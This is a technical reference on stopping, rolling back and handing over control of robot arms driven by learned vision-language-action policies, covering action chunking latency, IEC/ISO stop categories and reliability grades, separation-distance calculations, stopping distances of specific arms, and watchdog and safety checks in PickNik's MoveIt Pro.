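# Stopping, rolling back and handing over robots run by learned controllers

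## How a learned controller drives a robot, and what stop, rollback and handoff mean

Most industrial robots repeatedly follow a program in which an engineer has written down the positions the arm has to reach. A growing number instead run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into robot actions. Engineers train the network on recorded demonstrations, by trial and error, or both. The largest policies also accept instructions in words and are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Nobody can list in advance everything such a network will do, so the robot needs other layers around it that can halt the motion, return the robot to an earlier software version, or pass control to a person. These layers matter especially on arms and humanoids, which handle objects and often work within reach of people.

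### From camera image to motor

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a gearbox housing off a pallet and set it on a workbench. A skill layer divides the job into steps (grasp the housing, carry it, put it down) and selects the policy that runs at each step. This layer can be a hand-written list or a model. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes language models that choose among the skills a robot can execute, and a trained "meta-controller" that combines skills from a growing library. The skill layer may act only once every few seconds.

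The chosen policy uses the latest images to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, usually target positions for the joints or the gripper. Computing each action separately would be too slow. One computation of a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, but the software at the joints needs a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. If each chunk covers half a second to two seconds, the robot can execute one while the network computes the next.

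The robot rarely executes a whole chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a study of slow VLA computation, the policy predicts ten actions and the robot executes five before switching to a newer chunk. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at a time. Gao and colleagues report that π0 computes a new chunk every 16 actions (0.8 seconds) when the robot executes 20 actions a second, and every 25 actions (0.5 seconds) when it executes 50 a second.

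Next comes the controller, the conventional software that turns target positions into motor commands. In a common form it computes the torque *u* for each joint as

*u* = K(*q*\* − *q*) + B(*v*\* − *v*) + *f*

where *q*\* and *v*\* are the target position and velocity, *q* and *v* the measured ones, K the stiffness, B the damping, and *f* a correction for gravity, friction or contact loads. This loop runs up to 1,000 times a second, and a still faster one inside it sets the motor current. Some industrial robot controllers need input at 500 times a second or more and do not tolerate a late one, as *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) points out. No VLA that needs 50 milliseconds per computation can meet that rate without chunks or some other software in between.

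The safety controller is certified hardware and software, separate from this chain, that can stop the robot whatever the policy commands. It uses its own inputs, such as emergency-stop buttons, a scanner that detects people, and measured joint speeds.

| Layer | What it does | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill layer | chooses which policy runs | once per step of the task |
| Learned policy | predicts an action chunk | 50–300 ms per computation for a VLA; a chunk covers 0.5–2 s |
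| Controller | turns targets into torque and motor current | up to 1,000 times a second at the joints, faster for the current |
| Safety controller | stops the robot | watches continuously; acts within fractions of a second |

The weakness of this arrangement is that all the actions the robot executes from a chunk are based on a single observation, which keeps getting older. Zhang and Deng call the policy "blind" during this time. If the first action starts when the observation has age *A*, and the actions follow at intervals of Δ*t*, then action number *j*, counted from zero, is based on an observation of age *A* + *j*Δ*t*. In an example from Gao and colleagues, with a delay of 100 milliseconds and an interval of 20 milliseconds, the ages are 100, 120, 140 milliseconds and so on, even though the robot receives a new command 50 times a second. By the twenty-fifth action, the observation is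 580 milliseconds old, and a gripper moving at a quarter of a metre per second has travelled more than 14 centimetres since the camera captured it.

If somebody reaches into the path of the housing during that time, only the layers below the policy can respond, and the controller may respond badly because it cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. When the arm meets resistance, it falls behind its target, and in the formula above the torque grows with the position error until something yields or a limit trips. Softer settings for K reduce the force, and some robots add force sensors or springs for the same purpose. But even a well-tuned controller corrects only errors in following the target and in contact, so if the policy picks the wrong target, the controller will still move the arm there.

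### Why tests of a learned policy differ from tests of ordinary code

A programmer who changes a conventional robot program can list the changed lines, reason about what they affect, and write tests with a known right answer. A policy's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights instead of such lines, and developers usually find out how well it works by running it many times and counting the successes.

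Counts of that kind take a lot of work and are noisy. The developers of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, ran 80 trials on real robots for each of three versions that differed only in how coarsely they stored the weights. Gao and colleagues report success rates of 71.3% with the usual 16-bit weights, 58.1% with 8-bit weights and 71.9% with 4-bit weights. If lost precision were the only factor, the 8-bit version should have done better than the 4-bit one. The developers' explanation was that the 8-bit format slowed the computation, which changed the timing of the robot's responses. But if the trials are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 7.5 percentage points, so even a 13-point drop is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

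Retraining makes the comparison even harder. When engineers train a policy further on a new task, the update can change weights that earlier skills depended on, and the new file doesn't show which behaviour has changed. In one simulated experiment that Gao and colleagues review, performance on earlier tasks got worse after full retraining on new tasks. It also got worse with two standard remedies, mixing in old training data and penalising changes to important weights. A version that has improved at lifting housings may have become worse at putting them down. Engineers would find this out only by repeating the old tests, and only for the situations those tests cover.

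A wrong action can also look physically normal. An arm that carries the housing smoothly to the wrong bench breaks no limit on speed, force or position. In a simulated benchmark, researchers sped up a VLA by letting it skip 90% of the image patches that its own earlier outputs marked as unimportant. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% when the model reused old values for the skipped patches, and to 31% when it dropped them. Checks that compared individual actions for errors caught neither decline, because the effects built up over many steps. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in long manipulation tasks generally, where a robot can appear competent at each step while the risk accumulates, and the failure may appear only at a later contact. They separate formal guarantees from statistical and merely empirical evidence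 of safety, and find formal support weak for long tasks with much contact.

Tests of a policy are still useful, but the robot needs a means of being stopped even if the policy's success rate is good.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

A protective stop is one that a safeguard triggers, such as a scanner that detects a person. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand when something has gone wrong. Engineers specify how the machine comes to rest separately, using the stop categories of IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

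Take the arm again, halfway to the bench with the housing at shoulder height.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that inertia keeps the axes turning, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment. Each joint brakes as hard as it can, and the arm can leave its planned path as it does so, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. That company's arms make this stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related control system has a fault. The choice makes sense because a stop that doesn't rely on the motors still works when motor control has failed.

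In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered long enough to slow the arm along its planned path. Once the arm stops, the power goes off and the brakes hold the load. This is gentler on the housing and the grip, but it relies on the drives working for a moment longer.

A category 2 stop begins in the same way but leaves the power on. According to Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences*, the motors apply holding torque. On a Universal Robots arm, the safety-related control system monitors whether the arm stays where it stopped. Work can resume quickly, but the arm needs monitoring because it can still move under power if something goes wrong.

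The heavy part matters because gravity can still pull it down after the power is cut. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that vertical axes can descend when they lose power, and lists jointed-arm robots and robots that handle engines or gears among the clear examples. With the power off, the housing stays up only as long as the brakes hold. A gripper that needs electricity or air pressure to stay closed may also let go, unless it has a spring or valve to prevent that. So the safest category depends on what the robot is holding and who is underneath.

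### How reliable the stop itself has to be

Two scales describe how rarely a stop function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to protect anyone. Performance levels (PL) run from a to e and are defined in ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 4 and are defined in the IEC 61508 family of standards for electrical and programmable safety systems. The figures below combine the tables in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). The last column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

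| Grade | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, in |
|---|---|---|
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38–114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114–1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140–11,400 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11–114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114–1,140 years |

PL d and SIL 2 thus cover the same range. SIL has a second measure for functions needed no more than once a year, such as a smoke alarm in a home. It is the probability that the function fails when needed, which for SIL 2 must be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, notes that for machinery, with certain exceptions, only the hourly rate is relevant.

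Engineers calculate such rates from the reliability of the components, the share of faults that self-tests detect, the structure of the circuit, and its protection against a single cause disabling two channels at once. Measuring the rates by running the machine would take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot. Engineers follow separate rules to keep errors out of the safety software. Universal Robots, for example, has had all the safety functions of its arms certified to PL d with a "Category 3" structure, in which no single fault can disable the function. (This category is unrelated to the stop categories.) Neural networks are poorly suited to this kind of calculation, which is a large part of the case for a safety controller separate from the policy.

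The grade covers only the specified function. A PL d circuit that stops the arm when a person crosses a scanner line will do so very reliably, but it won't stop the arm from carrying a housing to the wrong bench. IFA says that safety-related controls reduce risk only if their designers defined the function correctly from the outset.

### Three responses and five questions

Suppose the arm, after a software update, begins to press the housing into its fixture at a slant. The force exceeds a limit and the robot stops. The stop acts on motion within fractions of a second but leaves the software unchanged, so the same policy may do the same thing if someone just restarts the robot. A technician then takes over by remote control and backs the arm out. This is a handoff, the transfer of control over the next movement from the policy to a human operator or back. Later the engineers trace the fault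 to the update and restore the earlier version, which is a rollback. A rollback does not stop an arm that is already pressing. It has to restore a combination of policy, skill, controller and configuration that worked together before, and it has to reach every affected robot, since a fleet can run several versions at once. For this reason, Gao and colleagues separate the release of a new policy from its activation, with a compatibility check on each robot in between.

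A team that has prepared only one of these responses will find the others missing at a bad moment. To compare how different robots, standards and laws handle them, it helps to treat each response as a contract, a stated agreement with five parts:

- trigger: what sets the response off, whether a signal, a measurement or a person?
- deadline: how fast must the response come?
- end state: in what condition does it leave the robot and whatever it holds?
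- restart authority: who may set the robot going again?
- record: what do the robot and its operators keep about the event?

The five-part contract is this reference's own way of comparing cases and is not taken from any standard. Some parts are easier to fill in than others. For example, the Universal Robots glossary entry on the category 0 stop gives a trigger (an exceeded limit or a fault) and most of an end state (power off, brakes on). It doesn't give a stopping time or cover restart or records. Those omissions are acceptable in a glossary, but a working installation needs all three.

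Under Gao and colleagues' definition, the chance that the whole path from sensor to actuator takes longer than the physical deadline *D* must stay below a tolerated miss rate. For the arm at the fixture, *D* is the time before the contact force damages the housing or injures a hand. An average response time is not enough to show that a system meets this requirement. A system that averages 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 900 could still miss a 100-millisecond deadline too often.

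## Protective and emergency stops on an industrial robot arm

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer ships it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, workpieces, fences and scanners, and sets requirements for the integrator, the company that assembles it. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions. The stops they specify act on the arm below the policy, so they work the same way whether an engineer or a neural network chose the motion.

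### Why the emergency stop has the lower grade

Part 1 of ISO (2025) lists three stopping functions: emergency stop, protective stop and normal stop, which is new. Operators need a way to halt the arm at the end of a shift without dropping what it holds, and they will press the red emergency stop button if it is the obvious choice. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, one aim of the normal stop is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

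ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops on all kinds of machines, requires the function to be available at all times and to override all others. The button latches when pressed, and releasing it must not by itself restart the machine. IEC 60204-1 allows a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which end with the power off, but makes an exception for machines on which cutting the power would create a new danger.

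The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety function. Part 2 now sets a separate level for each function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop and PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment, which requires more documentation. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative, but the table of contents of part 2 marks it as normative, meaning binding (ISO, 2025).

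The red emergency stop button does not need as reliable a circuit as the protective stop, because people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the arm. Engineers class the protective stop as a safeguard and the emergency stop as a complementary measure. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells users not to treat the emergency stop as a safeguard. It is used only after something else has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices, reaches the button and presses it.

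The ISO 13849-1 decision tree for choosing a performance level gives the same ordering. A designer considers how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. Serious injury, frequent exposure and some chance of escape lead to PL d. If exposure is rare instead, the result is PL c.

A better circuit would also improve the emergency stop only slightly, because the person is more likely to fail than the circuit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody presses the button in time in nine cases out of ten, that the robot runs continuously, and that a circuit fault stays hidden until a yearly test. At the worst end of PL c, with 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the circuit would be out of order about 1.3% of the time on average. At the worst end of PL d, the figure is about 0.4%. The upgrade would lower the chance that the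 emergency stop fails from 11.2% to 10.4%. For a scanner that works without human action, the same upgrade would lower the chance that a circuit fault prevents the stop from 1.3% to 0.4%, a much larger relative reduction.

Part 1 instead grades robots by how much harm they can do. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that Part 1 requires PL d or SIL 2 for Class II robots and only PL b or SIL 1 for Class I robots. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. An arm that lifts gearbox housings is in Class II.

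### The stops on two makes of arm

Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists the emergency stop on its arms as category 1 and the "safeguard stop", the company's name for a protective stop triggered by an external device such as a scanner, as category 2. People may walk into the scanner's field dozens of times in a shift, so it helps that a category 2 stop leaves the arm powered and able to resume immediately. An emergency stop is rare, and whoever pressed the button may not know what is wrong, so it makes sense to turn off the power and accept a slower restart.

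Doosan Robotics leaves more of the choice to the integrator. Its emergency stop can be STO ("safe torque off", which corresponds to category 0) or SS1 ("safe stop 1", category 1), with SS1 as the default. The protective stop can be either of these or SS2, which corresponds to category 2. The company also publishes the calculated rates of dangerous failure:

| Doosan stop function | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, in | Grade |
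|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ | about 4,000 years | PL e, SIL 3 |
| Protective stop | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | about 290 years | PL d, SIL 2 |

On this arm the emergency stop is almost 14 times as reliable as the protective stop, although part 2 sets a lower requirement for it. The levels in the standard are minimums, and a manufacturer is free to exceed them. The table doesn't show that the emergency stop protects people better than the scanner does, because the rate for the emergency stop doesn't include the chance that nobody presses the button.

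The rate for the protective stop also needs correcting. Doosan's table lists its trigger as protective equipment that the integrator connects to a terminal on the robot's controller, so the scanner's own failure rate presumably has to be added. Assuming a scanner rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total would be 4.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still within PL d. The limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour leaves about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for all the connected protective equipment.

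It is not yet clear from either company's arms what the 2025 edition will change in practice. Universal Robots' certificates are for the 2011 edition, and the company plans to have certificates for the 2025 edition by January 2027.

### From the scanner to a monitored standstill

Suppose the arm is carrying the housing to the bench at one metre per second while a laser scanner monitors the floor around it. A technician then walks into the scanner's field.

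The scanner typically takes some tens of milliseconds to make sure that it has detected a person and not a speck of dust. It then switches off two output signals. The stop signal is the absence of a voltage, so a cut cable also stops the arm. The two signals travel separately to the safety controller, which stops the arm when either disappears and reports a fault if they differ for too long.

Until the command reaches the drives, the arm carries on as before. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper on controlling robots near people, uses a simple model of this. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the robot keep its speed *v* for the whole reaction time *T*ᵣ and then slow down at a constant rate *a*, so the distance it covers is

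*s* = *v T*ᵣ + *v*² / 2*a*

An arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, stops after 0.5 seconds. It travels 10 centimetres before the brakes act and another 20 centimetres while braking.

In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the arm and the housing in place. Part 1 lists this state as a separate safety function called monitored standstill. On a Universal Robots arm, a fault or an exceeded limit leads to a category 1 or 0 stop, in which the power goes off. Hartmann and colleagues point out that part 1 now explicitly requires a robot to keep its position safely when the power fails, and covers the dangers of gravity and stored energy.

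### Reset, restart and work inside the fence

When the technician walks out of the field, Universal Robots lets the integrator decide whether the arm resumes by itself or waits for a manual reset. Doosan offers a third option, which lets a person resume the work by giving the arm a push, or "nudge", if the arm's tool is inside a zone that the integrator has set up for collaboration.

Whether automatic restart is acceptable depends mostly on whether someone could be near the arm undetected. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses the term "whole body access" for situations where a person can be completely inside the guarded space (ISO, 2024). If the scanner covers the entire floor up to the bench, its field is clear only when the person has left. But a light curtain that guards only the entrance can't detect a person who has already walked through it, so an automatic restart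 could start the arm beside them. For such layouts, ISO requires additional measures against an unexpected reset or restart. The reset button must also be out of reach from inside the guarded space, so that nobody can set the robot going while still in danger.

Resetting only confirms to the safety controller that the space is clear, and a separate, deliberate command starts the motion. According to Universal Robots, the 2011 edition did not explicitly require this separation, but the 2025 edition requires a restart interlock with the reliability of a safety function. The interlock doesn't check what the policy is about to do. If the robot executes action chunks, it may still have actions left over from before the stop, based on an image that may be minutes old and was taken before the technician moved the fixture.

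People sometimes have to work inside the fence while the arm moves, for example to teach it a position or find out why it keeps missing the fixture. The scanner can't protect them there, so other safety functions do.

One is the enabling device, a three-position switch on the teach pendant, the handheld panel for operating the robot. The arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing the switch all the way in stops the arm, because a frightened operator may do either. Part 2 requires the enabling function only under certain conditions, but according to Universal Robots, part 1 now requires the device on every robot. The company will stop supplying its standard pendant without the switch by early 2027.

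The other is reduced speed. Part 2 makes it mandatory, at PL d or SIL 2 by default, and caps it at 250 millimetres per second. In the example above, the stopping distance at that speed falls from 30 centimetres to less than 4, because the braking part shrinks with the square of the speed. The cap matters at least as much for the operator's reaction time as for braking, because the arm travels another 12.5 centimetres if the operator takes half a second to let go of the switch.

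A third requirement is that only one source at a time may command the arm, which the 2025 edition calls a single point of control. On Universal Robots arms, a policy running on a separate computer would send its targets through an external interface. That interface needs explicit permission, cannot start motion while the pendant has control, and must give up control when the pendant's user takes it back. A new chunk from the network therefore can't start the arm moving while a technician inside the fence has control through the pendant.

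Hartmann and colleagues report that part 1 of the standard requires manufacturers to document the grade, failure rate and response time of each safety function, and to secure the safety settings with means such as checksums, which reveal later changes. But part 1 has no clause devoted to logging individual stops. If the engineers want to know afterwards which version of the policy was running when the scanner tripped, they have to record it themselves.

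### How far away the scanner has to detect a person

The deadline for a protective stop follows from a distance. The arm has to be at rest before a person who has triggered the scanner can reach it, so a slower stop requires a larger field. ISO 13855 contains the calculation. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula of the current edition, from November 2024, as

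*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*_DS + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance between the point of detection and the danger zone, and must be at least 100 millimetres. *K* is a person's approach speed, taken as 2,000 millimetres per second for an outstretched hand and 1,600 for walking. The designer first calculates *S* with the hand speed. If the result exceeds 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but *S* must still be at least 500 millimetres. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, from another maker of safety sensors, has the same formula and walking speed.

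*T* is the time from the moment the sensor responds until the danger is over. It includes the time taken by the sensor, the safety controller and the arm's braking, plus a tolerance. On a new machine, the designer can calculate *T* or measure it ten times and use the longest result.

The other two terms are allowances. *D*_DS is how far past the safeguard a hand or arm can reach, whether over, under or through the field, before the safeguard responds. The allowance for reaching under is new in this edition, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. *Z* covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age.

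For the arm with the housing, *T* is 0.5 seconds. The hand speed gives 1,000 millimetres, which is above 500, so the walking speed applies:

1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s = 800 mm

The allowances are added to this distance. For a light curtain, an older formula given in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets the allowance for reaching through at 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For *d* = 30, the allowance is 128 millimetres. With an assumed 100 millimetres for *Z*, the curtain would have to be a little over a metre from the danger zone.

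If the robot may move anywhere within its reach, the danger zone is everything the arm could touch, and the calculation can ignore where the arm happens to be. The alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the person and the robot slows down or stops according to the distance between them. The robot's own movement toward the person then counts as well. Pilz gives the extra term for a moving hazard as

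*S*_M = *v*₀ *T* − (*d*/2) *t*ₘ² + (*a*/2) *t*²

Here *v*₀ is the speed at the start, *d* now stands for the deceleration and *t*ₘ for the braking time. The last part allows for a machine still accelerating at a rate *a* during the response time *t* of the safety controls. That part is zero for an arm at constant speed, and the rest gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres, the same stopping distance as before. The person and the arm must therefore be 1.1 metres apart, plus allowances. At 250 millimetres per second, the stop takes 0.2 seconds and the required separation falls to 0.44 metres, even with the faster hand speed that applies this close to the arm.

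A laboratory example from *Safe physical HRI* (2019) shows these numbers are realistic. The robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's approach alone accounted for 0.85 metres.

### Why the stop signal has to bypass the policy

An engineer might be tempted to let the policy handle people too. It already sees the camera image, and it could in principle slow down gracefully or move around the technician. Suppose the scanner's signal went to the policy as one more input, and that the arm received the resulting command after 0.95 seconds: 0.3 for the computation and 0.65 for the part of the previous chunk that it still had to execute. During that time a walking person covers

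1.6 m/s × 0.95 s = 1.52 m

The separation distance would grow from 0.8 to about 2.3 metres before allowances, and few workshops have that much room around a bench. Even a policy that always responded within 0.3 seconds and discarded the old chunk immediately would add almost half a metre.

The calculation also needs the longest response time, which nobody can state with any confidence for a neural network on an ordinary computer. Ten measurements are reasonable for a brake, which behaves much the same each time, but they could easily miss an occasional long delay in a computation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes the same difficulty in a work cell where the stop depends on uncertified software in the robot. Its separation distance is based on the worst stopping time that the researchers measured, and they do not present it as certified. A policy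 might also fail to command a stop, even if it responds quickly.

So the scanner has to be connected to the safety controller, and the safety controller to the drives, with the policy outside this path. The safety signals can still travel over a shared data cable. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 has requirements for safety signals on communication networks, including protection against delayed and corrupted messages. Universal Robots supports PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries such signals over industrial Ethernet at SIL 2. The policy may also receive the scanner's data and slow the arm early, which would prevent many stops, but the separation distance can't depend on the policy doing this.

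### How load, speed and posture change the stopping distance

The half second in the example suits a medium-sized arm, but large robots take longer to stop. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, a palletising robot that lifts up to 450 kilograms at a reach of 3.2 metres, contains test results at maximum speed, load and extension. The last column shows how far a person walks during the category 1 stop, excluding the sensor's reaction time.

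| Joint of the IRB 760 | Category 0 | Category 1 | Distance walked in category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 (base) | 32.9° in 0.75 s | 54.3° in 1.19 s | 1.9 m |
| Axis 2 | 20.4° in 0.47 s | 41.4° in 1.04 s | 1.7 m |
| Axis 3 | 21.5° in 0.48 s | 39.4° in 0.83 s | 1.3 m |

At full reach, a 54.3-degree turn of the base joint moves the end of the arm through an arc of about 3 metres, compared with about 1.8 metres in a category 0 stop. The ratio is similar for the small IRB 1200. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) lists the base joint of the 7-kilogram version as taking 0.23 seconds to stop in category 0 and 0.43 seconds in category 1.

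How quickly an arm stops also depends on its direction of motion. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, a manual page for Elite Robots' EC66, gives results at full speed and extension with the maximum load of 6 kilograms. The base joint, which turns horizontally, stops within 12 degrees and 0.21 seconds. The shoulder joint needs 34 degrees and 0.5 seconds when the arm is moving downward, because the brakes have to work against gravity.

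ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the IRB 1090 warns that a heavier load can give a shorter stopping distance than a lighter one. An integrator who tests only with the heaviest housing may therefore miss the worst case. A category 0 stop can be longer or shorter than other stops. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the CRB 1300 notes that it is not necessarily the worst case, depending on load, speed, application and wear. ABB's *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1* adds that category 0 distances vary with the individual brakes and joint friction, so two arms of the same model can differ.

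Most of these figures come from tests in which only one joint moved. Real motions usually involve several joints, and Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* warns that the movement of an overlapping axis can lengthen the stop. Manufacturers cover part of the range of operating conditions by testing at several settings. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, for instance, has graphs for 33, 66 and 100% of speed, payload and arm extension.

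The 2025 edition keeps those three steps and extends the measurements to category 2 stops, but Hartmann and colleagues report that it requires the measurements only for robots that cannot limit their own stopping time or distance. If a robot has such a limit, the integrator sets the maximum, and the robot must never move too fast to stop within that maximum. In the Universal Robots forum thread *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance (Other joint)*, kseo asked where to find figures for the three outer joints of a UR5e, because the manual covered only the base, shoulder and elbow. kseo was told to set the limit to the desired value instead.

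The limit is the better option for a learned policy, because the policy may combine speed, posture and load in a way that nobody tested. Without a limit, the integrator would have to plan for the worst combination that the arm can physically reach. With a conventional program, an engineer can look up the fastest movement near the bench and measure the stop from that movement.

### What the stops do not cover

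The distance calculation in ISO 13855 assumes a person aged 14 or over who walks or reaches, and does not cover running, jumping or falling. It also excludes ejected material, failures of mechanical parts and falling objects, so a housing that slips out of the gripper during a hard stop can hit someone standing at the correct distance.

Stopping the arm isn't always enough to protect even the person the safeguard detected. If the arm has pinned a hand between the housing and the fixture, a category 2 stop ends the motion but leaves the motors holding their position, with the hand still trapped. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore have clauses on moving the arm without drive power, so that people nearby can push it away.

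The functions also respond only to quantities defined in advance, such as a position, a speed, a force or an interrupted light beam. Universal Robots' list includes monitoring the payload's mass and centre of gravity, which is about as close as it comes to monitoring the state of the object. This might reveal that the gripper has picked up the wrong part or nothing, but the mass is the same whether the gripper holds a housing firmly or only by a thin flange.

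If a technician crosses the scanner's field while the policy is carrying the housing to the wrong bench, the arm will stop only because someone entered the field. When the field is clear and the arm resumes, it will continue to the wrong bench.

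## Watchdogs for robots that wait on a neural network for their next actions

An arm that runs a learned policy also needs a response for when its next actions don't arrive. The neural network may be slow, the connection may have dropped, or the program may have crashed, and at first the robot can't distinguish these cases. A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever an expected signal arrives and triggers a set response if the signal takes too long. The signal can be the commands themselves or a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

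MoveIt Pro, PickNik's software package for robot arms, is a good example because PickNik publishes its timing rules in detail. PickNik announced in *10.0.0* (2026), the release notes for the September version, that the package could run learned policies on real arms. The ExecutePolicy function does this.

### Requesting the next chunk while the arm moves

In synchronous inference, the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes one chunk of actions, takes a new image and stands still while the network computes the next chunk. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a study of vision-language-action control in additive manufacturing, used this arrangement in physical trials, where the robot executed all eight actions of a chunk before taking the next image. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot froze for about 71 milliseconds at each change of chunk.

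ExecutePolicy requests the next chunk of actions while the arm is still executing the current one. According to PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, each request contains the joint positions, the instruction and one image per camera. The request usually goes to an adapter, a small program that forwards it to the server running the network, which may be a different machine. The arm has moved by the time the response arrives, so ExecutePolicy drops the actions whose time has passed and blends the rest into the current motion. It also times the requests, starting with a warm-up request before the arm moves.

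Requesting the next chunk early doesn't guarantee a smooth transition, because consecutive chunks are computed from different images and may specify different arm positions for the same moment. Chef Robotics found that requesting early removed the freezes, but the arm still jerked. Some policies therefore take the unexecuted part of the old chunk as an extra input and continue from it, a technique called real-time chunking.

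### Four checks before the arm moves, and a gripper without them

Suppose the policy is steering the arm toward the gearbox housing on the pallet. ExecutePolicy applies four protections to what the network proposes.

The joint-limit check compares each joint's position, speed and acceleration with its limits, by default at 100 points per chunk. If any point breaks a limit, the check blocks the whole chunk. PickNik warns that the check can miss a brief over-speed if the points are too far apart.

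The collision check tests the arm against itself and against the planning scene, a 3D model of the surroundings. When checking against the surroundings, it treats the arm as 1 centimetre thicker than it is. The check continues throughout the run, so an object that appears in the model stops the arm, but the check can't detect a technician's hand that is missing from the model. ExecutePolicy reads the rules on permitted contact only once, at the start. If the engineer forgets to permit contact with the housing, the software rejects every chunk once the gripper touches the housing.

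The force check needs a sensor near the end of the arm. By default, the controller stops the run at 45 newtons along any axis or a torque of 10 newton-metres, but PickNik's cube-stacking example raises these limits to 250 newtons and 80 newton-metres. The engineer has to zero the sensor while nothing touches the arm. PickNik's *Joint Trajectory Admittance Controller* explains that the controller subtracts the force of any contact present during zeroing from all later readings, so this contact can no longer trigger a stop.

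ExecutePolicy smooths the chunks, and the controller rejects any join where position or velocity jumps by more than a set tolerance. The same tolerance determines how far the arm may stray from its path before the controller stops it. PickNik says the default of 0.01 radians is far too tight for learned policies, and its example uses 0.3. If the base joint is off by 0.3 radians, a tool 0.8 metres from that joint is 24 centimetres from its planned position. Loosening the tolerance so that chunks can join therefore also allows the arm to be pushed further off its path before the controller stops it.

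A gripper on a simple gripper controller gets none of the four protections. The software only keeps the gripper's targets within its mechanical range, so the policy can open the gripper while the arm holds the housing at shoulder height. This is a serious gap for heavy parts. A multi-fingered hand gets all four protections if it runs on the same type of controller as the arm.

### How long the network may take

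Let *H* be the number of actions in a chunk and *dt* the time between consecutive actions. The arm executes *c* actions from each chunk before switching to the next. *L* is the round-trip time from request to response, including time spent in the adapter and on the network.

The committed actions span (*c* − 1) *dt* seconds, because *c* points have *c* − 1 intervals between them. PickNik recommends that this time cover at least two round trips:

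(*c* − 1) *dt* ≥ 2*L*

A chunk also has to be long enough. When it arrives, *L*/*dt* of its actions are already out of date, and the rest must still include *c* usable ones:

*c* + *L*/*dt* ≤ *H*

So *c* has to be at least 2*L*/*dt* + 1 and at most *H* − *L*/*dt*. Both are possible only if 2*L*/*dt* + 1 ≤ *H* − *L*/*dt*, which gives

*L* ≤ (*H* − 1) *dt* / 3

PickNik's example has chunks of 50 actions, 0.1 seconds apart, so the ceiling on the round trip is 4.9 / 3, or about 1.6 seconds. With a round trip of exactly 1.6 seconds, only *c* = 33 or 34 would work. The example commits to 20 actions (*c* = 20), so it can tolerate a round trip of up to 1.9 / 2 = 0.95 seconds.

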